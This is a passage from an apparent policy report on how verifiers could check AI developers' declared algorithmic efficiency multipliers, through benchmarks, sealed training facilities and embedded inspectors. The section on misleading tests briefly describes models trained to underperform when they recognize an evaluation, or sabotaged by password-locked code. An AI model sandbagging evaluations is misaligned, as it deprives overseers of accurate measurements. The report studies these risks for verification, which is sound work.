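The equation treated all developers' methods as equally good at any given date. A verifier needs to know how developers differ, so even a precise result would not have given any company's multiplier. The assumption may also have biased the estimate of average progress, as Whitfill (2025) argued in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Developers learn how good their methods are from small experiments before deciding how much compute and data to use. If those with better methods also use more data, a statistical model attributes some of the methods'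 effect to the data and underestimates progress. If better methods instead allow developers to use less data, the model overestimates progress.

The evidence on the size of the bias is suggestive. In controlled experiments, which hold the method fixed, the exponent for data is about 0.37, while the 2024 study estimated it at about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so Whitfill concluded that the rate might be about nine times too high. If that applied to the overall rate, the halving time would be more than six years instead of 8.4 months. Whitfill called this a first-pass estimate, because the studies differ in many other ways, and did not claim to know the direction of the bias. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between better methods and more data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

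Whitfill's proposed remedy is to run experiments in which researchers assign the compute or the method themselves. A verifier that trains its own family of reference models does this, since it uses one recipe and chooses the compute at each scale. Selection by developers therefore can't bias the slope of the resulting curve.

### Capability scores as the measure

The nearest public equivalent to the full procedure uses benchmark scores instead of loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a single capability number and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, so that a model scores 50% when the two are equal. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. They then assumed that

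capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the recipe. To find k, they used three families from Meta, LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, each with four models that shared a recipe. These played the part of the reference models.

From the average k of 0.168, they estimated that the compute needed for a given capability fell about 6x a year, but estimates across the three families ranged from 1x to 50x. Much of this spread came from differences in k, which was 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. They could not explain the low value for Llama 3.1.

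With the average k, multipliers of 3 and 10 differ by 0.168 × ln(10/3), or about 0.2 capability units. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025 were all within about 0.2 units of one another, so the verifier would have to detect a difference only about as large as the spread among those models. The compute equivalent of a 0.2-unit gap also depends on the slope used. It is 2.7x with Llama 2's slope and 5.3x with Llama 3.1's.

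The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same approach to newer models. In November 2026, Epoch AI moved it to a Bayesian model, which gives each score a range of plausible values. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models were 0.84 units apart on the older scale, so 0.2 units on that scale is roughly five points on the index. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Using the average k, that interval corresponds to an uncertainty of about 2.2x in compute in either direction, not counting uncertainty about the slope.

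The estimate depends much more on the slope at this distance. Llama 3.1-405B, the largest model in the three families, scores 129.0. By the same rough conversion, matching Claude Fable 5 with Meta's methods would take about 1,100 times the compute of Llama 3.1-405B using Llama 2's slope, 4,400 times using the average slope, and 120,000 times using Llama 3.1's own. Developers have since published stronger models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 at 146.5, but published models can serve as a reference family only if their training recipe and data are also public.

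A single score also hides differences between skills. In September 2026, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two points above Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points below it in software engineering. That five-point swing is about as large as the score difference between multipliers of 3 and 10. The choice of skills to test could therefore determine which company appears to have the better recipe.

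### How fast a measured multiplier goes out of date

Other estimates of the annual rate differ by far more than the verifier can tolerate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. It finds that the compute required fell by 16x to 60x a year between 2023 and 2025. Its overall guess for the next year is about 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. These figures measure catch-up, the fall in compute needed to match what someone has already achieved, which may differ from progress at the frontier.

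Fitting a trend to a handful of models can also give absurd results. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the first author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency kept improving fivefold every month, the gain over a year would be 5¹², or more than 200 million.

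Controlled experiments find much slower progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained models with representative public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, at five compute budgets up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They read the multipliers off the resulting curves, much as a verifier would, using ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave 12.0x and better models 3.7x. Together they gave about 15x over six years (1.57x a year), well below the product of the two, which is about 44x. Patel and Han warn that these budgets are too small to show many gains that appear at scale, and that they did not study synthetic data. The choice of measure mattered even in this controlled setting. At the largest budget, one newer recipe did worse than the 2019 recipe on the benchmarks but better on held-out text.

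Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3x a year, close to the 2024 figure, but bases this on the falling price of running models rather than the compute needed to train them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that such matching numbers describe quite different things.

In his review, Ho reports estimates of annual progress ranging from 1.1x to 300x. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still thinks several-fold annual progress is likely, partly because different approaches support that conclusion. His own best guess, which includes post-training, is 10x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x.

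A declaration on the model form expires after six months, so up to half a year of this progress can occur before it expires. The table applies each central rate to a developer whose multiplier was 3 when last measured, assuming the developer improves at the field's average rate.

| Estimate | Central rate per year | Multiplier after six months |
|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 1.57x | 3.8 |
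| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7x | 4.9 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6x | 7.3 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10x | 9.5 |
| MIRI, overall guess | 20x | 13.4 |

If efficiency improves at Ho's best-guess rate, a multiplier correctly measured at 3 would rise to nearly 10 before the declaration expires. A verifier that relies on old measurements would have to either test new models every month or two or set the next allowance as if the multiplier had already risen.

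### What can mislead the test

A developer can train a model on material that closely resembles a benchmark, which raises its score more than its general ability. The verifier then overestimates the model's effective compute. A developer under a cap has no reason to want a high estimate, but many will have trained this way anyway to impress customers, so an honest developer could appear to be in violation. Ho thinks the practice calls for only slightly more scepticism about fast progress, because models generalize to some extent. The verifier can reduce the problem by writing new tasks, keeping them secret, and comparing the model's scores on them with its scores on public tests.

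**Distillation** from a stronger model also raises the estimated multiplier. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The procedure above would give DistilBERT an apparent multiplier of about 30. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate for this reason.

The cancellation result limits this problem. Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's would change the multiplier but not C_ref, which depends only on what the student can do. A cap on the finished model would therefore treat a copy made with little compute almost like the powerful original, which drafters may want. But a multiplier taken from such a copy is a poor basis for the developer's next allowance unless the next run also has a teacher.

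**Weak elicitation** has the opposite effect. Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability with good prompts, suitable tools and enough reasoning time. A verifier that does this badly gets a low score and infers too little compute from it. If Heim's figures for fine-tuning and prompting are right, poor elicitation alone could hide the whole violation. Using the same set-up for the reference models helps only if they respond to it as the tested model does. The verifier can also give several independent teams a fixed budget to get the best score they can, then use the highest. The developer knows best how to prompt its own model, but under a cap it has little reason to help.

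**Deliberate underperformance**, the form of cheating that Larsen described, is harder to deal with. The developer could submit a weakened model, or train one to do badly only when it recognizes a test. A capable model might also underperform without the developer intending it. Tests that resemble ordinary use are harder to recognize, and a verifier with access to the model's weights can briefly train it on problems similar to those in the test to see whether its scores jump. For a product on sale, the verifier can compare its results with what customers get, since a developer that weakened the public version would lose business. This check isn't possible for a model used only inside the company. A suspicious pattern can justify further questions, but none of these checks proves that a model performed as well as it could.

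### Could it tell 3 from 10?

The fairest threshold between multipliers of 3 and 10 is their geometric mean, about 5.5, which is a factor of 1.8 from each. To classify a developer correctly 95% of the time, the verifier needs a standard error of no more than a factor of about 1.44. This requires estimating the reducible loss to within about 3.5% on the shallower curve or 6% on the steeper one, including all sources of error.

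Estimating the multiplier from outside looks possible if the developer cooperates. Patel and Han estimate a combined gain of 15x, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 11x to 20x, or roughly a factor of 1.36 either way. They had full access to both recipes and worked at a tiny scale, and they expect the true uncertainty to be larger because they could not tune every setting. A verifier with the pre-trained model, hidden test text and a reference model within a factor of ten of the cap might be about as precise. It could then probably distinguish a multiplier of 3 from one of 10, but not 3 from 5, because that would require a standard error below 1.2x.

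Public scores are not precise enough to verify a declared multiplier. With the uncertainty that Epoch AI reports for Claude Fable 5, a verifier would choose the wrong side about one time in nine even if it knew the slope exactly. It does not know the slope, and estimates of that model's effective compute based on the three Llama families differ by a factor of about 100. Public scores are better suited to comparing one leading developer with another.

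If the verifier has ruled out leaked tests and a teacher model, a reading far above the cap is strong evidence of a violation. A low reading is much weaker evidence of compliance, because a developer can lower it on purpose. On the extrapolated curve used earlier, a developer whose true multiplier is 10 could make it appear to be 3 by raising its model's loss by about 0.03, on a total of 2.13.

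## Re-running the method in a sealed facility

A verifier that cannot trust a finished model can test the training recipe instead. In a sealed test, the developer brings its recipe into an isolated data centre that both sides have inspected. The machines there train models with that recipe and with the reference recipe, using equal compute, and only an agreed result leaves the building. The verifier can learn how efficient the recipe is without seeing it. But the test has to be far smaller than the real training run, and the developer may bring a different recipe from the one it uses.

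### The facility

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a report led from the University of Oxford, proposes such a building, called a neutral mutually verified data centre, for checking AI agreements in general. A third country or an international body would control it, and both parties would inspect and then monitor the hardware. Nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Each party might also keep the right to wipe or destroy every memory device in the building without asking the other.

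The simplest barrier for data is an air gap, with no outside connection and couriers delivering encrypted files and their keys separately. Alternatively, the building's network gateway could encrypt all outgoing data with two keys, one from each side, so that neither side could read it alone. Inside, the machines would use confidential computing, a chip feature that hides a program and its data even from whoever operates the hardware. Both sides could review the non-secret parts of the code, and the hardware would confirm that it was running that code.

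Many of the parts needed for a sealed facility already exist. Nvidia builds confidential computing into its Hopper and Blackwell chips, and arms-control inspectors have long experience of checking buildings and equipment. But Nvidia did not design the Hopper version to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, which a state could attempt. A detailed record of a chip's power use can also leak data even when confidential computing is on. Harack and colleagues think construction could begin immediately, but they know of no public, robust solution to the security problems. Letting two rivals inspect the site makes those problems harder. It is also unclear how the parties' monitoring equipment would report to them across an air gap.

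Most of their proposal concerns checking records of training and use. On efficiency, they only briefly suggest running small experiments on known datasets to estimate how a secret algorithm scales. The procedure below combines that suggestion with the rest of their design.

### From commitment to deletion

1. The parties agree on the terms of the declaration, including the reference recipe, the measure of performance and the compute scales. They also agree on the form of the result.
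2. The developer encrypts its code, data and settings and hands over a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the files without revealing them. The verifier does the same for its hidden test text, so neither side can change its material later.
3. Both sides contribute to a random draw, which selects the exact run sizes, the random seeds and the sample of the developer's data to use.
4. The machines decrypt the files, compare them with the fingerprints and begin training. A counter that both sides have inspected stops each run at its compute budget.
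5. A program that both sides have read scores the models, fits the two scaling curves and calculates the multiplier at each scale.
6. The facility releases the result at a time that the parties chose beforehand, because the length of a run could reveal something about the method.
7. Both sides watch the machines erase the models, data and logs. Staff destroy any storage device that either side still doubts.

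The developer has to bring its data as well as its code. Testing the code on a public dataset would protect the developer's data but leave out the data's contribution, which Patel and Han found to be the larger source of efficiency gains. The random sample in step 3 matters because small runs need little data, so a developer that chose the sample itself could pick unusually poor text and make its recipe look inefficient. If data and model size grow in equal proportion, a test at 10²² FLOP uses about 1/300 as much data as a run at 10²⁷ FLOP.

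### Keeping the comparison fair

Researchers already run open contests of this kind. AlgoPerf, organized by the industry consortium MLCommons, compares training algorithms by how quickly they reach a set level of performance on fixed hardware. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the first competition, in which entrants could change the training algorithm but not the model. In the main track, the organizers tried five settings from each entrant's chosen range, repeated this with five sets of random seeds and took the median. They created extra tasks only after the entrants had frozen their code, so nobody could tune for those tasks.

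The organizers supported two programming frameworks, and small software differences led to speed gaps of up to 60% between versions of the same task. They later reduced most of these gaps to within 12%. Speed does not affect a multiplier based on operation counts, but the frameworks also set a model's starting weights differently by default, which can change how well the model learns. A sealed test would need to check such defaults in both recipes.

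The parties could also disagree about how carefully to tune the reference recipe. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later round with 13 entries. Second place went to what was effectively a very well-tuned AdamW, an optimizer developers have used for years. Researchers promoting a new method benefit from a weak baseline, but a developer under a cap wants a strong one, because a stronger reference lowers its multiplier. The verifier has the opposite incentive to the developer. The parties can limit the dispute by freezing the reference recipe and giving both recipes the same tuning budget.

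Tuning the developer's recipe inside the facility would also expose a crude way to cheat, in which a developer could bring its real method with a badly chosen learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each adjustment. Results in the 2026 round were highly sensitive to this setting, so a modest automatic search should improve such a recipe sharply. But searching takes a lot of computing time. Scoring one entry in the main track of the first competition took about 3,469 hours, or nearly five months, on a machine with eight graphics processors, even though the models were small by today's standards.

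MLCommons' other contest, MLPerf, compares hardware and software systems, so it tries to hold learning efficiency constant. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, if a run needs fewer passes through the data than the reference version with the same settings, the organizers adjust its result to remove the advantage. Dell Technologies' *MLPerf Training introduction* describes software that compares each submission's learning curve with the reference curve. A sealed test would measure the advantage instead of removing it, but it could use a similar comparison to check the facility. Anyone can run the public reference recipe elsewhere, so if its curve inside the facility differs from the published one, the machines are faulty or someone has tampered with them.

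MLPerf also shows how much chance affects repeated runs. After the organizers drop the best and worst results and average the rest, the averages still vary by very roughly 5% on most tasks. Noise of that size would not hide the difference between multipliers of 3 and 10.

### An accurate test of the wrong scale

A precise measurement still applies only to the scale of the test. Suppose a recipe is worth 3x at 10²² reference FLOP and its advantage grows as C^0.1:

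multiplier at C = 3 × (C / 10²²)^0.1

At 10²⁷ reference FLOP this gives 3 × 10^0.5, or about 9.5. A test at 10²² would correctly measure a multiplier of 3 and appear to confirm the declaration. The developer could then use 3.3 × 10²⁶ physical FLOP, and because the multiplier keeps rising, the resulting model would be equivalent to about 3.6 × 10²⁷ reference FLOP, which is 3.6 times the cap, even if the developer was honest and the test worked perfectly. The assumed growth is also much slower than the C^0.28 that Gundlach and colleagues found for transformers over LSTMs.

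*Rethinking LLM Advancement* illustrates how much a method's value can change with scale. The researchers trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Both trained for the same number of steps, so the larger one took roughly twice the compute. Two of the changes they tested simplify attention, the mechanism that relates each word to others. Multi-query attention shares some intermediate results, and sparse attention considers only some of the earlier words. They also tested layer normalization, which keeps the model's internal values in a stable range, and rotary embeddings, which encode word order.

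| Change | Efficiency gain, 50 million parameters | Efficiency gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Layer normalization | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Layer normalization, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together | 3.48x | 1.80x |

Sparse attention needed nearly twice the compute of the unmodified version in the smaller model, but about the same amount in the larger one. A verifier that tested only the smaller model would have concluded that sparse attention made the recipe worse. The combined gain in the last row almost halved in the larger model, so a small test can also overstate a multiplier.

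The pattern is more reliable than the exact figures. FlashAttention reorganizes the calculation to suit the hardware without changing the mathematics, so its score of 1.06x on its own in the smaller model probably reflects chance. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the unmodified version (3.418 against 3.542), which is hard to reconcile with a gain below 1. Two model sizes this close together also cannot establish a trend. Extending a line through the combined gains would turn the 1.80x advantage into a large disadvantage after another tenfold increase in compute.

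Small experiments can still show that a method is useful. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute behind 36 pre-training innovations used in the leading open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more compute than training GPT-2 took, or on hardware equivalent to eight H100 chips. The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, far less than a single run at 10²² FLOP.

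These figures don't show that eight chips could measure a multiplier at 10²⁷ FLOP. Barnett counted the experiments in the papers that introduced each innovation, and notes that confirming a method at scale often takes much more compute. The sample also leaves out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount required grew about 2.5x a year. If that continued, the median requirement would reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, so a facility large enough when it opened could soon be too small even to repeat the original experiments.

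### What testing at several scales costs

By testing at several scales, the verifier can measure how the multiplier changes and extrapolate the trend to the cap. The example recipe's multiplier would clearly grow, from 1.9 at 10²⁰ reference FLOP to 2.4 at 10²¹ and 3.0 at 10²². The table assumes that the standard error at each scale is 10% and that the multiplier follows a straight line on logarithmic axes. The machines train each recipe three times at each scale, on H100 chips running at half their rated speed.

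| Scales tested, in reference FLOP | Standard error after extending to 10²⁷ | Time on 1,000 chips | Compute, as a share of the 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰, 10²¹, 10²² | Factor of 1.5 | 1.5 days | 0.02% |
| 10²², 10²³, 10²⁴ | Factor of 1.3 | 5 months | 2% |
| 10²³, 10²⁴, 10²⁵ | Factor of 1.2 | 4 years | 20% |

The test that uses the least compute is not quite precise enough, since the verifier needs precision within a factor of 1.44 to tell a multiplier of 3 from one of 10 reliably. The middle test is precise enough, but on 1,000 chips it would take most of the six months for which the declaration is valid. Using 10,000 chips would cut that to about two weeks, but both sides would have ten times as many chips to inspect. These figures leave out tuning. MLPerf (2020) found that good settings carry over surprisingly well between systems of similar scale, so the facility might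 not need a full search at every size. The parties could also cut the facility's compute by nearly half by training most of the reference models elsewhere, since the reference recipe is public.

The weakest assumption is that the straight line continues beyond the tested sizes. In the 2026 AlgoPerf round, the Muon optimizer rose from sixth place to first when the organizers made the targets 12% easier. Kasimbeg and colleagues also cite work by Wen and colleagues in which Muon did best in short training runs but fell behind two rivals in longer ones. The ranking of two methods can therefore change outside the tested range. A developer that knows the largest test size could choose methods that only begin to help above it. More repetitions at the same sizes would not reveal this, so the verifier would have to test closer to the cap or allow a margin for what it cannot test.

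### Whether the developer uses the recipe it brought

The developer could still bring an older, weaker recipe to the test. To prevent this, the agreement can require the developer to commit to a production run's exact recipe files before the test and then use the same files in that run. Harack and colleagues suggest a registry that stores a fingerprint of each algorithm with its owner's name. If the production code has a different fingerprint, the verifier knows the developer changed something. The verifier also needs proof from the run itself that the production machines ran the registered code.

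Changing one character in a file produces a completely different fingerprint. The developer therefore has to commit to a single program that chooses the model size, amount of data and other settings for any compute budget. Otherwise, the small test and the large run would need different files. AlgoPerf similarly lets entrants choose the batch size (the number of examples per step) for each task but requires them to fix everything else in advance. The parties would also need to decide which bug fixes require a new test.

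A single program could still contain an instruction to use a weaker method whenever the budget is below 10²⁵ FLOP. The fingerprints would match, and the test would accurately measure the weaker method. Harack and colleagues describe a similar trick, in which the training code makes a model perform badly unless the user enters a password. They expect automated tools to catch obvious attempts but doubt that tools alone would be enough. If they are right, someone both sides trust may have to read the code.

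### Budgeting what the result reveals

The parties can limit how much information the released result contains by limiting how many values it can take. A result with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to a single yes/no question.

| Result released | Possible values | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier from 1.0 to 10.0, to one decimal place | 91 | 6.5 bits |
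| One of four bands | 4 | 2 bits |
| Whether the multiplier is within an agreed limit | 2 | 1 bit |

The real amount is often lower. If the verifier was already 90% sure the recipe would pass, a yes/no answer carries about half a bit of information on average.

A strict limit on the number of bits released protects the developer even if the scoring program is rigged to leak information. A rigged program could hide pieces of the recipe in the last digits of an exact multiplier. A hundred characters of code take up 800 bits as ordinary text, so leaking them would take more than 120 exact results, or 800 yes/no answers. A single answer can still reveal a breakthrough, though, because the limit doesn't control how valuable each bit is.

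Less precise results can also reduce the developer's compute allowance. Suppose the bands are below 2, from 2 to 4, from 4 to 8, and above 8, and the verifier has to assume the top of the band. A developer with a multiplier of 3 would then count as having 4, so keeping the exact figure private would reduce its allowance by a quarter, from 3.3 × 10²⁶ to 2.5 × 10²⁶ physical FLOP.

Each additional test reveals more information. If a verifier can change the limit each time, four yes/no answers can narrow a multiplier between 1 and 16 to a range only 19% wide. If it can also request tests with one component removed, the answers begin to show which parts of the training method matter. Harack and colleagues raise a similar concern that a set of checks for particular algorithms could reveal a good deal about how a developer trains its models.

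The agreement should therefore fix the limit in advance and allow one result per recipe. The facility can test many scales and skills internally, but releasing one of four bands for each combination of three scales and five skills could reveal up to 30 bits instead of 2. A failed run also reveals information, so adding "the test did not finish" to a yes-or-no result raises the maximum from 1 bit to 1.6. If the developer makes a new declaration every six months, a four-band result would reveal at most 4 bits a year, although a rival could still see the developer move from one band to the next.

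### Lessons from nuclear warheads

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. Radiation measurements can help confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead, but they can also reveal its design. The usual solution is an information barrier, a device that analyses the measurements internally and shows only a green or red light. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) describes two requirements that make such devices hard to build. The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that the host, who usually stores the device, has not tampered with it. A sealed training facility would have to meet both requirements with thousands of chips.

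Some warhead tests check agreed attributes, such as whether an object contains at least a certain mass of plutonium. Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency took this approach in a joint project from 1996 to 2002. But once the thresholds are fixed, the host knows exactly which forms of cheating will pass. A yes/no test of a multiplier has the same weakness if the developer knows the scales in advance. The alternative is to compare each warhead with a template, a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

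Glaser and colleagues wanted to make that comparison without recording anything secret. They explain the idea with two bags of marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that the bags hold the same number without revealing it. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts an equal, randomly chosen number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob checks nine pairs of his choice. Alice then empties the two bags into the last pair, one bag per bucket, and Bob counts the totals. Equal totals show that the bags matched, but Bob can't tell how many marbles they held because he doesn't know the starting number.

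In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the same three researchers applied this to radiation detectors. The host secretly loads two detector arrays with the negative of the reference warhead's image. If the tested warhead matches, its image and the negative add up to a uniform picture, which the inspector can safely see. The inspector chooses at random which array to use on which warhead, so a special negative prepared for a fake has only an even chance of being used on that fake. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. The published evidence came from computer simulations. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, a 2015 American Physical Society newsletter article, reported relatively little progress since the paper.

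The random choice would be useful in AI verification, where a developer could commit to the recipes for several planned runs and the verifier could then pick which one to test. The developer would have to prepare every recipe as if it might be chosen, and the facility would release fewer results. The zero-knowledge comparison is harder to adapt, because it shows that two objects are the same, while a multiplier measures how different two recipes are. The machines also need the recipe in usable form to train with it. A sealed test is therefore still an information barrier, and its secrecy depends on the hardware not leaking what it has read.

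## Sending inspectors who may see the method but not report it

A sealed test measures whatever recipe the developer submits, which may not be the one it uses. An inspector inside the company can look for the recipe in use by reading the company's records and questioning the people who train its models, and then report only whether the declared multiplier is right. The records may be better evidence than a new test because the company made them for its own decisions. The drawback is that the inspector still knows the method after leaving.

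### Evidence the company already has

A large training run takes months, so developers first try a recipe on small models, fit a scaling curve and forecast how the large model will perform. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A company that got these forecasts wrong would choose the wrong model size or back the wrong method. The company's records also cover full-scale runs, which would be too expensive to repeat in a sealed facility.

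In the running example, the extrapolated curve used earlier gives a final loss of about 2.16 for a multiplier of 3 and about 2.13 for a multiplier of 10. A company whose recipe had a multiplier of 10 would probably have forecast a loss of about 2.13 before the run began. A planning document with that forecast would contradict a declared multiplier of 3.

| Evidence | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
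|---|---|---|
| Internal scaling curves | How the recipe's performance grows with compute, up to the company's largest runs | Whether the company has a better recipe with a curve of its own |
| Ablation records | Which changes the company tested, when, and how much each seemed to help | The combined gain, since individual gains do not multiply reliably |
| Training code and its version history | Which methods the recipe contains | How much they help |
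| Run logs | The code, data, settings and compute of a run, and how its loss fell | Whether the company has shown every run |
| Forecasts and budget requests | What managers thought the recipe was worth before the run | Whether they were right |
| Staff interviews | Whether projects or records are missing | The size of any gain |

An inspector could start with the log of the declared run, identify the code the run used, and find the scaling curve the company used to plan it. If the company measured that curve on its own test text, the inspector would have to run the agreed test on the saved models instead. The verifier can then compare the result with the reference recipe's curve.

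Undeclared methods are harder to find. The inspector could list every change the company has adopted since its last declaration and ask where each appears in the new one. Experiments take computing time, so the inspector could also pick 50 blocks of cluster time at random and ask for the records of each. If 5% of the blocks went to experiments with no records, the sample would include at least one 92% of the time. The company could still attach a false record to a real experiment, and the sample would miss experiments run on unlisted chips.

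Once inspectors rely on these records, the company has a reason to falsify them. It could keep a second set, discuss important results only in person, or move the best experiments to another site. Engineers need accurate figures to do their work, so a false set would be hard to maintain across a large company. Records from before the agreement are the least likely to be false, but they go out of date within months.

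Interviews are most useful for learning what the records omit. They are poor at measuring gains, because even honest people misjudge them. In a 2025 randomized trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they had become 19% slower. Secrecy can also limit interviews, as it does documents. Anthropic interviewed its own researchers about an unusually fast rise in its models' capabilities and concluded that people, not AI, had made the advance. It called this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it could least substantiate publicly, because the details were sensitive. It told outside reviewers more.

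A false declaration also depends on everyone who knows the real figure staying silent. An agreement could give employees a private channel to the inspectors, protection from dismissal and perhaps a reward. That would make lying riskier for a company with hundreds of researchers, though less so if only a few of them know how well a method works. A whistleblower in a state programme risks far more than dismissal. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. Inspectors can best use a tip to decide where to look, since the employee may be mistaken or have a grudge.

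### The nearest existing inspection

No published arrangement with outside evaluators covers verifying an efficiency multiplier. The closest work is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

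Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Better training methods are an obvious alternative explanation. But METR compared Anthropic with its own past rather than with a public reference recipe, so it estimated a change in the pace of progress, not an efficiency multiplier. The estimate also depended heavily on definitions. The main figure was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other choices of analysis gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Even inspectors with good access would therefore need a declaration that fixes its terms in advance.

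Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described this evidence as confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, but it found some of them hard to describe without revealing what was removed. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of the risks from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies withheld nothing important to the conclusions, apart from cases noted in the text. Inspectors of multipliers should expect heavier redaction, as in the first assessment, because evidence of efficiency helps a company's competitors, whereas evidence of a misbehaving model may embarrass the company.

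Private access still changed what METR could conclude. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and conceded that the speed-up might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A developer whose multiplier is close to a limit could be tempted to word its declaration the same way, and only someone with the private figures would notice.

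People outside the company have to trust METR on all this. A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December but acknowledged that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. A rival government would be in the same position as the committee but would have much less reason to trust the company or the evaluator.

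### What current access covers

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a longer-term arrangement, begun in October 2026, that gives six METR staff "employee-like access" to Anthropic. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. One category is information about model architectures, which is part of the training recipe. The arrangement is for assessing risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic lists compute and training information among the things it considers too commercially sensitive to publish.

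OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announces agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The resources OpenAI may share include model checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with researchers, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These would help greatly in checking a multiplier, but OpenAI grants them according to what each assessment needs, and the initial assessments concern alignment and safeguards. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert human control (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will monitor and debug training runs by studying models' internal workings.

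OpenAI's terms are tighter than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its six-week pilot is not comparable to employee-like access. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on each request for more access and can ask for redactions of intellectual property. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. In an efficiency inspection, that rule would weaken interviews on matters that no document covers, where they are most useful.

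Evaluators who depend on written questions learn still less. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, described the process in July 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had to show in advance how each question related to misalignment, so it could ask whether a model reasoned in a form humans cannot read, but could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. A friend of Cotra's compared this to auditing a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner whether they knew of any doors that might be unlocked.

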